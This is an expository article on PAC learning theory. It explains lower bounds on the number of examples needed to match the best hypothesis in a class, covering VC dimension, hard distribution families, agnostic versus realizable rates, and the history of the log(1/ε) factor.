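# How many examples it takes to match the best hypothesis in a class: lower bounds and the log(1/ε) gap

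## The learning problem and what a lower bound on sample size says

In statistical learning theory, the sample complexity of a learning problem is the number of random labelled examples a learner needs before it can predict new labels almost as well as the best rule in some fixed set. An upper bound can be proved by analysing one particular learner, but a lower bound must hold for every possible learner. In the simplest case, researchers had upper and lower bounds by the late 1980s that agreed up to constants and a factor of log(1/ε), where ε is the accuracy the learner has to reach. It took decades to work out when that factor is necessary.

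### A cutoff on a line

Suppose a clinic measures a blood marker on a scale from 0 to 1 and wants a cutoff for predicting disease (label 1) at or above it and health (label 0) below it. The clinic has data from ten past patients.

| Marker | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

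No cutoff gets all ten patients right. A cutoff of 0.5 gets two wrong (those at 0.34 and 0.71), and any cutoff outside the gap between 0.47 and 0.55 gets at least three wrong. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) means picking a rule with the fewest mistakes on the sample, which here is a cutoff in that gap.

The clinic cares about future patients, though. The *error* of a rule is the probability that its prediction differs from the label on a fresh example from the same source. Suppose that, unknown to the clinic, markers are spread evenly over the scale, the true boundary is at 0.5, and one label in ten is wrong at random. Then a cutoff t has error 0.1 + 0.8·|t − 0.5|, because between t and 0.5 the rule is wrong nine times in ten instead of one time in ten. The *hypothesis class* H is the set of rules we compare the learner against, in this case all cutoffs. The lowest error of any rule in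 H is the *best achievable error*, L*, which is 0.1 here. The learner's *excess error* is its error minus L*, which it could have avoided by choosing the best rule in H. Every cutoff in the gap has excess error of at most 0.04.

Ten patients could also have been a bad draw. With probability 1 in 1,024 all ten markers fall below 0.5, and then the sample holds almost no clue to where the boundary lies. So no learner can promise a small excess error with certainty, and the theory asks for a promise with two tolerances: the excess error is at most ε, except with probability at most δ. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996), in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition*, write the requirement as

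sup P{ L(g) − L* > ε } ≤ δ,

where g is the rule the learner outputs from n examples, L(g) is its error, and the supremum runs over all allowed distributions of inputs and labels. They attach a sample complexity to each learner separately. Taking the best learner gives a number that belongs to the problem itself: the smallest n at which some learner meets the requirement under every allowed distribution. The even spread of markers and the 10 percent noise play no part in that number. They describe one distribution out of all those the learner has to be ready for.

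The number of examples needed depends heavily on which distributions are allowed. *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) distinguishes the two standard cases. In the *realizable* setting, L* = 0, so some rule in H predicts every label correctly. The *agnostic* setting has no such assumption. Labels may be noisy, or they may follow a pattern that no rule in H can express, such as a disease that shows up at both very low and very high marker values. L* might then be 0.4, and a learner with error 0.41 would still be successful because it nearly matches the best rule in H. In both settings, the examples are independent draws from one distribution.

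A *proper* learner must output a member of H, while an *improper* one may output any rule. ERM is proper. The extra freedom helps little with cutoffs, where a majority vote among three cutoffs is just the middle cutoff. But if H contains the rules that assign 1 inside some interval and 0 outside it, a majority vote can produce a rule outside H. For example, the majority of [0, 10], [0, 2] and [8, 10] assigns 1 only on [0, 2] and [8, 10], which no single interval can do. Only an improper learner may output this majority rule, and that freedom is central to much of the history of the log(1/ε) factor.

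### Shattering and the VC dimension

The number of points that H can label in every possible way is a better measure of how hard H is to learn than the number of rules in H. For example, there are infinitely many cutoffs, but on ten distinct points they produce only 11 of the 1,024 possible labellings. H *shatters* a set of points if it produces every labelling of that set. The *VC dimension* d, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that H shatters. One shattered set of k points is enough to show that d is at least k, but showing that d is below k requires proving that H shatters no set of k points.

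For cutoffs, d = 1. A cutoff at or below a point x labels it 1 and a cutoff above x labels it 0, so H shatters {x}. H cannot shatter two points a < b, because labeling a as 1 and b as 0 would require a cutoff that is at most a and also greater than b.

For intervals, d = 2. Given two points, an interval can contain both, either one alone, or neither. With three points a < b < c, no interval produces the labelling 1, 0, 1, since any interval that contains a and c also contains b. On ten points, intervals produce only 56 of the 1,024 possible labellings.

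Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989), in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, work out the dimension of richer classes. Unions of up to s intervals have dimension 2s, and axis-parallel boxes in k-dimensional space have dimension 2k. If H contains all finite unions of intervals, it shatters arbitrarily large sets, so d is infinite.

The value of d matters for lower bounds because the labels of some points in a shattered set don't constrain the labels of the others, even if the learner knows that a rule in H produced them all. A learner that has never seen a given point of the set can therefore only guess its label.

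### The order of "every" and "some"

Suppose a theorem gives the lower bound m(ε, δ) on sample complexity. Spelled out, the theorem is:

*For every learner and every n below m(ε, δ), there is an allowed distribution under which the learner, given n examples, has excess error above ε with probability above δ.*

The distribution comes last in that sentence. It may depend on the learner, and it may change with n.

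The lower bound means that every learner given too few examples does badly on some distribution, and that distribution can differ from learner to learner. No single distribution is hard for all learners, because for any fixed distribution there is a learner that ignores its data and always outputs the best rule in H for that distribution. In the clinic example, this learner always outputs 0.5, so it has zero excess error without seeing any patients. If the boundary moves to 0.9 and everything else stays the same, the same learner has an excess error of 0.32.

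A lower bound of 5,000 examples rules out only a guarantee, made before seeing any data, that 500 will be enough whatever distribution the data come from. Someone can still train a good classifier on 500 examples of a particular task, because the bad distribution for that learner is a different one. The bad distribution may also change as n grows, so the lower bound does not describe the learning curve of any single task.

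Devroye and colleagues consider the objection that focusing on the worst distribution is too pessimistic. They reply that a learner typically has no information besides the training data, so it has to be prepared for the worst. That seems a sound reason to study the worst case, but someone who knows more about the source can shrink the set of allowed distributions, which may reduce the minimum number of examples needed. The realizable setting is the standard example.

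The proofs usually show that a bad distribution exists without identifying it. They average a learner's failures over a finite *hard family* of distributions and conclude that at least one member must be bad for that learner. The proof of the 1/ε² bound below works this way. Randomization doesn't help the learner, since the lower bounds of Devroye and colleagues, as they remark, also hold for randomized rules.

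Lower bounds also differ in which hypothesis classes they cover. The one that Blumer and colleagues prove holds for every class of dimension d, apart from a few trivial ones. A 2024 theorem of Hanneke and colleagues about proper learners shows only that hard classes exist. For given d, n and L* in a certain range, they construct a class on which every proper learner incurs an extra logarithmic factor under some distribution. Other classes with the same d, such as cutoffs, could still be easier.

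### Computing time, and classes with infinite dimension

These bounds count examples and ignore computation. Blumer and colleagues define a learner as any function from samples to rules, even one that a computer could not evaluate in reasonable time, or at all. This makes lower bounds stronger, since they hold even for a learner with unlimited computing power. But an upper bound may be useless in practice, because the learner that achieves it may be infeasible to run.

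A theorem in Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994), *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning*, shows that finding a near-best hypothesis can be computationally hard even when few examples are enough. Let H be the class of conjunctions over k yes-or-no variables, such as "fever and not cough". Each variable is included, negated, or left out, so H contains about 3^k rules. Shattering d points takes at least 2^d different rules, so d is at most 2k, and a modest sample is enough for ERM. Yet no algorithm that has to output a conjunction can find a near-best one in polynomial time for every distribution, unless RP = NP (that is, unless randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time). The proof turns minimum set cover, a standard hard problem, into a learning task. The result holds even if the algorithm receives the exact formula that generates the labels, so the obstacle is optimization,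 not lack of data.

When d is infinite, no amount of data gives a guarantee that covers all distributions. Devroye and colleagues state that for every n, every learner and every value below 1/(2e), about 0.18, there is a distribution with L* = 0 on which the expected error exceeds that value. A learner that met the guarantee with ε = δ = 0.05 in the realizable setting would have expected error of at most ε + δ = 0.1, so no n is large enough.

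Such classes can still be workable in practice. Blumer and colleagues describe an algorithm for finite unions of intervals that works well from a fairly small sample if the true rule is a union of few intervals. The sample it needs grows with the number of intervals, and no single n is large enough for every union.

### Where the model came from

Vapnik and Chervonenkis started publishing on pattern recognition in the 1960s, and a central paper came out in English in 1971. They studied when the error rates observed on a sample are close to the true error rates for all rules in a class at once, the condition that makes ERM work. According to Devroye and colleagues, few people knew these papers at the time.

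Valiant (1984) reached a similar guarantee from computer science in *A Theory of the Learnable*. Valiant's learner calls a routine that returns random positive examples, and it may also ask an oracle whether an input of its choosing is positive. For every target program in the class and every distribution of positive examples, the learner must run in polynomial time and, with high probability, produce an approximately correct program from the same class. A single parameter h controlled both tolerances (ε = δ = 1/h in today's notation), though Valiant noted that two separate parameters would be more precise. The framework later became known as "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. Blumer and colleagues then joined the two lines of work by proving that, under a mild technical condition, a class is learnable with a finite sample size that works for all distributions if and only if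 its VC dimension is finite.

Valiant's model was realizable, meaning that the labels came from a rule in the class. In 1992 David Haussler used decision theory to generalize the model and drop this assumption. Kearns and colleagues built on his framework and called the setting "agnostic" because the designer of the algorithm gives up the belief that nature has a simple explanation. They mostly studied how much computation such learning takes, whereas Haussler had studied how much data it takes. In their agnostic PAC model, an arbitrary unknown function still determines the label of each input. Current usage, as in Hanneke and colleagues, allows any joint distribution of inputs and labels, so the labels can be noisy.

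### The two classical rates

Up to constant factors, the number of examples needed is

- (d + log(1/δ))/ε in the realizable setting, where L* = 0
- (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic setting

Hanneke and colleagues state the same rates as excess error for a fixed sample size n. The excess error is of order (d + log(1/δ))/n in the realizable setting and the square root of that in the agnostic setting. Setting either expression equal to ε and solving for n gives the corresponding sample size in the list above.

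For d = 10 and ε = δ = 0.01, the formulas give about 1,460 examples if some rule in H is perfect and 146,000 without that assumption, ignoring constants and using natural logarithms. Halving ε doubles the realizable figure and quadruples the agnostic one. Increasing the confidence has less effect, since cutting δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises both figures by less than a third.

The first upper bounds were slightly worse than this. In the realizable setting Blumer and colleagues proved that any learner that outputs a rule in H with no mistakes on the sample succeeds once n reaches

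max( (4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) ).

The δ term in the upper bound has the right form, but the d term has an extra factor of log(1/ε). A known lower bound has d term (d − 1)/(32ε) for small ε and δ, so the upper and lower bounds match asymptotically except for the logarithm. In the agnostic setting, the corresponding early upper bound in Devroye and colleagues has a d term of order (d/ε²) log(d/ε²). The extra logarithmic factor comes from how these proofs count the labellings that H produces on a sample.

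In practice, the gap between the constants in these formulas matters more than the logarithm. The constants 8 and 1/32 differ by a factor of 256, whereas the factor log₂(13/ε) is about 10 at ε = 0.01 and about 24 at ε = 10⁻⁶. But the logarithm grows as ε shrinks, while the constants stay fixed, so the growth rate of the required sample size was unknown until the logarithmic gap was closed.

For one kind of class, a bound without the log(1/ε) factor follows from a lemma already in Valiant's paper. Valiant considers an urn with marbles of S types in unknown proportions, and shows that after 2h(S + ln h) random draws, the unseen types make up less than 1/h of the urn with probability above 1 − 1/h. Suppose each type has a label and H contains all labellings of the S types, so that d = S. A learner that memorizes the labels it has seen can only be wrong on unseen types, so with ε = δ = 1/h it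 needs at most 2(d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples. This argument works because the domain has only d points. Most classes of dimension d have a far larger domain, and memorizing labels does not help on unseen points.

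## How families of hard distributions force a minimum sample size

Memorizing labels works in Valiant's urn because every type of marble has one fixed label. But when labels are noisy, two patients with the same marker value can have different diagnoses. One past patient is then only weak evidence about the next, so the learner has to see the same value many times to find out which diagnosis is more common. The proof of the agnostic lower bound derives how many repetitions are needed, first at one point and then at all d points of a shattered set.

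### One point and two coins

Suppose every example has the same input x, and H contains one hypothesis that labels x as 1 and another that labels it as 0. Every class with d ≥ 1 has such an input. The labels are independent flips of a coin that comes up 1 with probability either 1/2 + c or 1/2 − c, and the learner doesn't know which.

The learner can only choose a label for x. The more likely label has error 1/2 − c, which is L*, and the other has error 1/2 + c, so the wrong choice has excess error 2c. If 2c is slightly above ε, the learner fails exactly when it picks the wrong label.

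A learner that always outputs 1 never fails under the first coin but always fails under the second. To bound the worst case for every learner, we can choose between the two coins with a fair toss before the learner sees any data. The majority label in the sample is then more likely to be right, so majority vote has the lowest average failure probability of all learners. If it breaks ties fairly, it fails equally often under both coins by symmetry. Any other learner has an average failure probability at least as high, and the larger of its two failure probabilities is at least that average. So every learner fails at least as often as majority vote under at least one of the coins.

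How often is that? After n flips, the more likely label leads the other by 2cn on average, while the lead fluctuates randomly by about √n. Majority vote fails when the fluctuation wipes out the lead, which happens with probability of about Φ(−2c√n), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For 2c = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, 2c√n has to reach 1.645, and this takes about 1,080 examples. Here is the same calculation for other values, to the nearest ten:

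| Failure probability δ | Examples for 2c = 0.05 | Examples for 2c = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,080 | 4,330 |
| 0.01 | 2,160 | 8,650 |
| 0.001 | 3,810 | 15,270 |
| 0.000001 | 9,020 | 36,130 |

Halving the bias quadruples the number of examples, because the lead grows like n and the fluctuation only like √n. The number grows much more slowly as the allowed failure probability δ shrinks. Cutting δ by a factor of 50,000 takes only a little over eight times as many examples, because Φ(−t) shrinks roughly like e^(−t²/2).

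The normal approximation is not a proof, but a short one exists. Let p(s) and q(s) be the probabilities of a sample s under the two coins. Whatever label the learner chooses on seeing s, it is wrong under one of the coins, so its average failure probability is at least ½ Σ min(p(s), q(s)). Devroye and Lugosi (1995), in *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning*, bound such sums with Le Cam's inequality:

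Σ min(p(s), q(s)) ≥ ½ (Σ √(p(s)q(s)))².

The sum on the right is √(1 − 4c²) for a single flip and the nth power of that for n independent flips. Every learner therefore fails with probability at least ¼(1 − 4c²)ⁿ under one of the coins. This exceeds δ as long as n is below roughly log(1/(4δ))/(4c²), which is 643 examples for 2c = δ = 0.05. By Hoeffding's inequality, log(1/δ)/(2c²) examples, here about 2,400, are enough for majority vote. The answer of 1,080 lies between the two. With 2c just above ε, the minimum is of order log(1/δ)/ε².

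The general lower bound in *Neural Network Learning*, a textbook by Anthony and Bartlett (2009), starts from the same two-coin problem. This step requires only that H contain two hypotheses that disagree on some point, and the VC dimension enters later.

### A coin on every point of a shattered set

Now take a shattered set x₁, …, x_d and give each point its own coin. Each input is drawn uniformly from the d points, and the coin at x_i gives the label 1 with probability 1/2 + cσ_i, where the sign σ_i is +1 or −1. Each of the 2^d sign patterns defines a distribution, and these distributions form the hard family.

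Because H shatters the set, some hypothesis in H picks the more likely label at every point, whatever the signs are. So L* = 1/2 − c for every distribution in the family, and the learner's excess error is 2c times the fraction of points where it picks the less likely label.

The proof chooses the signs by d fair coin tosses and studies the learner's average performance. This technique, due to Patrice Assouad, reduces the problem to d copies of the two-coin problem. For x₃, for instance, the 1,024 distributions form 512 pairs whose members differ only in σ₃. Within a pair, the labels at x₃ are flips of one coin or the other. The rest of the sample has the same distribution either way, so it provides no evidence about σ₃. Even if the learner uses the whole sample to label x₃, it can't do better on average than a majority vote among the labels it saw there.

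If a learner's expected excess error, averaged over the family, is at least v, then it is at least v under some member of the family, which is enough for a lower bound. The average could in principle be much smaller than the maximum, but here the two are equal for the best learner, majority vote with fair tie-breaking, because it has the same expected excess error under all 2^d sign patterns.

What changes with d is the number of useful examples. A point receives N of the n examples, where N is random with mean n/d. Let w(k) be the probability that the majority of k labels at a point is wrong. Any learner's average excess error is then at least 2c times the expected value of w(N). Kontorovich and Pinelis (2018), in *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model*, show that

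w(k) ≥ ½(1 − 2c√k).

The expected value of √N is at most √(n/d), by Jensen's inequality, so the average excess error is at least

c(1 − 2c√(n/d)).

When constructing the family, we are free to set 2c = ½√(d/n) as long as n ≥ d/4, and the expression then equals ⅛√(d/n). A learner therefore needs at least d/(64ε²) examples to guarantee an expected excess error of at most ε. For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is about 1,560 examples.

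Sample complexity is about the probability of failure, though, and a learner could have a large expected excess error because of rare but very large errors. In this family the excess error never exceeds 2c, so if its expected value is v, it exceeds ε with probability at least (v − ε)/(2c − ε). Setting ε to v/2 makes this lower bound 1/7. So for ε up to 1/8 and n up to d/(256ε²), every learner has excess error above ε with probability at least 1/7 under some member of the family.

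A learner that meets the guarantee for a small δ has to cope with both constructions. It needs at least the larger of the two sample sizes, hence at least half their sum, which is of order

(d + log(1/δ))/ε².

This holds for every class of dimension d because the distribution can put all its weight on a shattered set, and what H and the learner do elsewhere then does not affect the error. Kontorovich and Pinelis make this reduction explicit.

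Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved the lower bound in the 1970s and Michel Talagrand proved the matching upper bound in 1994, according to *Optimal lower bounds for Quantum Learning via Information Theory* (Bab Hadiashar, Nayak and Sinha, 2023). Anthony and Bartlett combine the two bounds in one theorem. For all ε below 1/40 and δ below 1/20, the sample complexity lies between two constant multiples of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², and ERM achieves the upper one. The sample complexity in the fully agnostic setting therefore has no log(1/ε) factor, and the early upper bounds that included one were loose.

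### The leading constant

The choice 2c = ½√(d/n) was convenient for the algebra. A normal approximation shows what the best choice is. Suppose each point receives about n/d examples, and write t = 2c√(n/d), the ratio between the expected lead of the better label and its random fluctuation. Majority vote is then wrong at a given point with probability of about Φ(−t), so the expected excess error is about

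2cΦ(−t) = √(d/n) · tΦ(−t).

For d = 10 and n = 1,000, each point gets about 100 examples and √(d/n) is 0.1:

| t | Cost of a wrong label, 2c | Share of points labelled wrongly | Expected excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.025 | 40% | 0.0100 |
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 31% | 0.0154 |
| 0.75 | 0.075 | 23% | 0.0170 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 16% | 0.0159 |
| 1.5 | 0.150 | 7% | 0.0100 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 2% | 0.0046 |

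As the coins become more biased, the learner gets fewer points wrong, but each mistake adds more to the excess error. The product tΦ(−t) peaks at t ≈ 0.752, where it equals 0.16997. So the hardest member of this kind of family makes the expected excess error about 0.17√(d/n), and reducing it to ε takes about 0.029d/ε² examples.

The uniform family is already the worst, at least approximately, even if the d points can have unequal probabilities and different biases. If point i has probability p_i, it receives about np_i examples, and the most harmful bias at that point contributes about 0.17p_i/√(np_i) = 0.17√p_i/√n to the expected excess error. The sum of the √p_i reaches its maximum, √d, when all the p_i are equal.

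Kontorovich and Pinelis prove an exact formula for the minimax expected excess error of the class of all labellings of d points, valid for every n and d. As n/d grows, the formula approaches 0.16997…√(d/n), which has the same constant as the heuristic calculation. They also identify a learner that achieves the minimax value. At each point, it predicts the majority label in the sample, using the first label observed there to break a tie and a fair coin if the point doesn't appear in the sample. Any other version of ERM on these d points differs only in how it treats ties and unseen points, which changes worst-case performance by at most order d/n, a negligible amount next to √(d/n).

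The learner is exactly as likely to be wrong with two labels at a point as with one. If the two labels agree, the second changes nothing, and if they disagree, they tie and the learner has to guess. The same holds for any even number of labels compared with the odd number just before it.

The limit is also a good approximation for small samples. Kontorovich and Pinelis compute a lower bound of 0.1676√(d/n) for five examples and two points, and 0.1747√(d/n) for 50 examples and 20 points.

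The constant is exact only for the easiest class of each dimension d, the class of all labellings of a d-point domain. A class of the same dimension on a larger domain may be harder by a constant factor. Kontorovich and Pinelis think finding the exact constant for the hardest classes is beyond current methods.

### Constants in the literature

Textbook bounds are usually much weaker than this. As Kontorovich and Pinelis restate it, Anthony and Bartlett proved that when n ≥ 12.8d, every learner has excess error above √(d/(320n)) with probability at least 1/64 under some distribution. This implies an expected excess error of only 0.00087√(d/n), about 195 times smaller than the true value. Kontorovich and Pinelis raise the probability to 0.238 while keeping the 320, or reduce the 320 to 41.3 while keeping the probability at 1/64. They also found a mistake in the 2014 textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz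 and Shai Ben-David, where the stated lower bound of 8d/ε² is 4,096 times larger than the d/(512ε²) that the proof gives.

The ⅛√(d/n) bound derived above first appeared in a 2009 paper by Jean-Yves Audibert, who used a different method. In *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016), Arunachalam and de Wolf obtain a very similar constant by counting bits of information.

One label from a coin with bias c carries 1 − h(1/2 + c) bits about the direction of the bias, where h is the binary entropy function. This is about 2.9c², or 0.0018 bits when 2c = 0.05. A learner that mislabels only a fraction q of the d points must have obtained at least d(1 − h(q)) bits about the directions of their biases, so it needs at least d(1 − h(q))/(2.9c²) examples. Choosing c so that an excess error of ε corresponds to q = 0.24, which is about the best choice, gives a lower bound of d/(61ε²).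 Arunachalam and de Wolf state essentially d/(62ε²), minus a correction that makes the bound positive only once d is on the order of 100. This method gives a weaker bound than d/(34.6ε²) partly because it counts the full 2.9c² bits for every label, although later labels at a point partly repeat what earlier ones revealed.

| Source | Minimum number of examples | Guarantee that requires it |
|---|---|---|
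| Anthony and Bartlett | d/(320ε²) | failure probability below 1/64 |
| Kontorovich and Pinelis | d/(320ε²) | failure probability below 0.238 |
| Kontorovich and Pinelis | d/(41.3ε²) | failure probability below 1/64 |
| Audibert | d/(64ε²) | expected excess error at most ε |
| Arunachalam and de Wolf | about d/(62ε²) for large d | expected excess error at most ε |
| Kontorovich and Pinelis | about d/(34.6ε²) for small ε | expected excess error at most ε |

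With constants this small, the single coin often gives the larger lower bound. Take d = 10 and ε = δ = 0.05. One coin requires about 1,080 examples. For ten coins, converting the expected excess error into a failure probability as above, with the best choice of c, gives about d/(50ε²), or only 80 examples. At δ = 0.05, the d-dependent term becomes the larger one only when d exceeds about 130. A more careful count of how many points the learner gets wrong would lower that threshold. Still, when d is small, most of the provable minimum comes from the confidence requirement, which the usual asymptotic formula doesn't show.

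### Which assumptions matter

The lower bound holds even if the learner uses randomness. A randomized learner chooses at random among deterministic ones, and each of those has an average excess error of at least v over the hard family, so the randomized learner does too. Randomness helps only at points the learner has never seen, where an adversary can exploit a fixed guess but not a coin toss. Kontorovich and Pinelis show that this changes the result only by the negligible amount that separates the versions of ERM.

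Letting the learner output a hypothesis outside H doesn't help on this family, because H already contains a hypothesis for every possible labelling of a shattered set. The logarithmic penalty that Hanneke and colleagues prove for proper learners must therefore come from other distributions, where L* is small.

Knowing the distribution of the inputs doesn't help either, because it is uniform on the same d points throughout the family. Unlabelled examples are therefore useless to the learner, however many it has. Even if it were given c and the full list of 2^d candidate distributions, it would still have to infer the d signs, and only labels carry information about those.

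Some input distributions are easier than the uniform one. Suppose one of ten points has probability 0.91 and the other nine have 0.01 each. The sum of the √p_i is then 1.85 instead of √10 ≈ 3.16, so for small ε the worst choice of biases requires only about a third as many examples. Majority vote achieves this reduction without knowing the probabilities, so telling the learner the distribution adds very little.

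Another way to strengthen the learner is to give it quantum examples. A quantum example is a quantum state that combines all possible labelled examples, weighted by their probabilities, and measuring it in the usual way yields one ordinary random example. A learner could try to process many of these states together before measuring them. Arunachalam and de Wolf proved that this reduces the number of examples needed by at most a constant factor in the agnostic setting. Their information-counting argument lost a logarithmic factor for quantum examples, so they proved the sharp bound by other methods. Bab Hadiashar and colleagues later traced the loss to the step that adds up the information in each example as if none of it overlapped, and repaired the argument.

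The 1/ε² bound does depend on allowing random labels. If a fixed function determined every label, even a function outside H, the problem would be realizable on the d points of the shattered set, because H contains every labelling of them. Memorizing labels would then work again, and the bound would drop to 1/ε.

An adversary with a larger domain can still imitate noise by replacing one point with many points on which each relevant hypothesis is constant, and fixing a label for each point in advance by tossing a biased coin. As long as the sample rarely contains the same point twice, the labels look like fresh coin flips. How well this works depends on the *diameter* K of the class, the largest number of inputs on which two of its hypotheses can disagree. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) show in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* that when K is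 finite, about K^(1/3)/ε examples are enough, with d and δ fixed and logarithmic factors ignored. For some classes, this many are necessary.

The cube root comes from a contest between the fake noise and memorization. Suppose two hypotheses disagree on K points with total probability p, one labelling them all 1 and the other all 0. The adversary fixes the labels with coins of bias c, all leaning the same way, and the learner doesn't know which. Here is a rough version of the calculation:

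- The learner sees about np labels from these points, so it can't tell which way the coins lean until np is about 1/c².
- If it guesses the wrong direction, this costs it about 2cp on the points it hasn't seen.
- It can memorize the labels it has seen. The best hypothesis in H is wrong on nearly half of those points, so memorizing wins back about (np/K) · p/2.

When np is about 1/c², the loss outweighs the gain only if c is at least of order K^(−1/3). An excess error of ε then requires p to be about ε/c. Solving np = 1/c² for n gives roughly 1/(cε), which is K^(1/3)/ε when c is of order K^(−1/3).

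For K = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, this is 1,000 examples up to constants and logarithms, compared with 10,000 when coin flips decide the labels. The advantage of fixed labels largely disappears when the diameter is infinite. Ben-David and colleagues cite a 2014 result of Shai Ben-David and Ruth Urner that every class of infinite diameter needs at least log(1/δ)/ε² examples up to a constant, and that for every d some class needs the full (d + log(1/δ))/ε². The agnostic rate can therefore be forced without random labels, but only on classes whose hypotheses can disagree in infinitely many places.

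The adversary has two other freedoms. First, L* may be close to 1/2, as it is for every member of the hard family when c is small. Assuming that L* is small would exclude the whole family. Second, the adversary knows n before choosing c. The most harmful bias shrinks like √(d/n), so the hard distributions vary with n, as Devroye and Lugosi point out about the bad distributions in their own bounds.

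Suppose the adversary chooses 2c = 0.075 to suit 1,000 examples at d = 10, and must then keep that distribution as the sample grows. The expected excess error of majority vote is 0.0170 at n = 1,000, about 0.0050 at n = 4,000, and about 0.0001 at n = 16,000. If the adversary could choose a new distribution for each sample size, the error would be 0.0085 at n = 4,000 and 0.0042 at n = 16,000. For any fixed c, the excess error eventually falls exponentially in n/d, so no single distribution in this family stays hard at every sample size.

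## How the minimum depends on the best achievable error

A small L* rules out the family of nearly fair coins that forces 1/ε² examples. As L* shrinks, the number of examples needed falls roughly in proportion, until L* reaches about ε. Below that, the number stays near d/ε, even if some hypothesis has zero error.

### When some hypothesis makes no errors

If L* = 0, memorizing labels works again, so an adversary can exploit only the points the learner hasn't seen. Spreading the probability evenly over a shattered set leaves few such points. With ten equally likely points, the chance that 100 examples miss a given one is about 1 in 38,000.

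The hard distributions make all but one point of the shattered set rare. Each of these d − 1 points has probability p, and the last point has the remaining 1 − (d − 1)p and always has label 0. A single fair coin toss determines each rare point's label, which then stays fixed. Some hypothesis in H matches all the labels, whatever the tosses, because H shatters the set.

The sample misses a given rare point with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the learner's label for it is then wrong half the time. Averaged over the 2^(d−1) labellings, the expected error is at least

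½(d − 1)p(1 − p)ⁿ.

A larger p makes each mistake add more to the error but also makes the point more likely to appear in the sample. Setting p = 1/n is about the best compromise and gives a lower bound of roughly (d − 1)/(2en) on the expected error. For d = 10 and n = 1,000 this is 0.0017, a tenth of the 0.017 bound from nearly fair coins. Devroye and Lugosi credit the (d − 1)/(2en) bound to Vapnik and Chervonenkis and to later work by Haussler and co-authors.

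A bound on the probability of failure takes a little more work. In 1989 Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, gave the rare points a total probability of 8ε and argued as follows:

- Among (d − 1)/(32ε) examples, an average of (d − 1)/4 fall on rare points. With probability at least 0.08, the sample contains no more than half of the rare points.
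- The learner then has to guess at half of the rare points or more, so on average it mislabels at least a quarter of all of them. Its expected error is at least 2ε.
- The error can't exceed 8ε if the learner is right about the common point. An average of 2ε is then possible only if the error exceeds ε with probability above 1/7.

Multiplying the two probabilities gives a little over 0.011. So for d ≥ 2, ε ≤ 1/8 and δ ≤ 1/100, every learner, including improper learners and those with unlimited computing power, needs at least (d − 1)/(32ε) examples.

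Devroye and Lugosi improved this bound to (d − 1)/(12ε), for δ ≤ 1/20 and ε < 1/2. They count wrong guesses directly. If the sample misses J rare points, at least J/2 of the guesses are wrong with probability at least 1/2, so they only need to show that J is often large. Their estimate of how much J varies is crude because it must cover d = 2. When d is large, J stays close to its mean, and the constant can approach 1/(2e) ≈ 1/5.4, the constant in the expected-error bound.

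The confidence term needs only one rare point, with probability just above ε. The sample misses it with probability of about (1 − ε)ⁿ, and for one of its two possible labels the learner then errs at least half the time. To keep the failure probability below δ, n has to be at least about log(1/(2δ))/ε. Blumer and colleagues had already proved a lower bound of order log(1/δ)/ε + d, and Ehrenfeucht and colleagues raised it to

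(d + log(1/δ))/ε.

Devroye and Lugosi state the confidence term as log(1/δ)/(8ε), for ε ≤ 1/8 and δ small enough compared with d.

For d = 10 and ε = δ = 0.01, the two terms that depend on d are 28 and 75 examples, while the lower bound from a single rare point is about 390. As in the agnostic setting, the confidence requirement accounts for most of the provable minimum when d is small. The early upper bound of Blumer and colleagues is about 83,000 examples for these values.

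For some classes, such as conjunctions over k yes-or-no variables, the lower bound was tight from the start. There are k inputs with exactly one false variable. For any subset of these inputs, the conjunction of their false variables labels that subset 0 and the rest 1, so d is at least k. For the upper bound, a hypothesis with error above ε labels n examples correctly with probability at most e^(−εn), and there are about 3^k hypotheses. ERM therefore succeeds with (k ln 3 + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, which is within a constant factor of the minimum.

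The same argument works whenever ln |H| is of order d, and Ehrenfeucht and colleagues apply it to several other classes of Boolean functions. But the classes of half-spaces and axis-parallel boxes contain infinitely many rules, and for these the upper and lower bounds still differed by a factor of log(1/ε). The researchers asked whether some learner can always avoid this factor.

### When every hypothesis makes some errors

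To get a fixed L* above 0, Devroye and Lugosi keep the rare points and make their labels random. Each time a rare point appears, its label is 1 with probability 1/2 + c or 1/2 − c, depending on a hidden sign for that point. The common point always has label 0. The best hypothesis picks the more likely label everywhere, so

L* = (d − 1)p(1/2 − c).

L* can now be small even when the coins are nearly fair, because the noise is confined to a region of probability q = (d − 1)p, which is about 2L* when c is small. With L* = 0.01, about 98 percent of the examples fall on the common point and are useless, and the labels of the other 2 percent are nearly fair coin flips.

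On average each rare point appears np times, or about 2L*n/(d − 1). The two-coin calculation then shows how large the bias can be while its direction remains hard to detect. Devroye and Lugosi choose

c = √((d − 1)/(8nL*)).

The learner mislabels a constant fraction of the rare points, and mislabelling all of them would add 2cq, or about 4cL*, to the error. So the expected excess error is of order √(L*d/n). With the normal approximation from the uniform family, the worst case is about 0.24√(L*(d − 1)/n).

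With ten rare points, L* = 0.01 and n = 100,000, the most harmful bias is 2c ≈ 0.05. Each rare point appears about 210 times, yet the learner still mislabels 23 percent of these points on average, and its expected excess error is about 0.00025. If the same 1 percent of wrong labels were spread evenly over all examples, a majority vote at each point would almost never be wrong.

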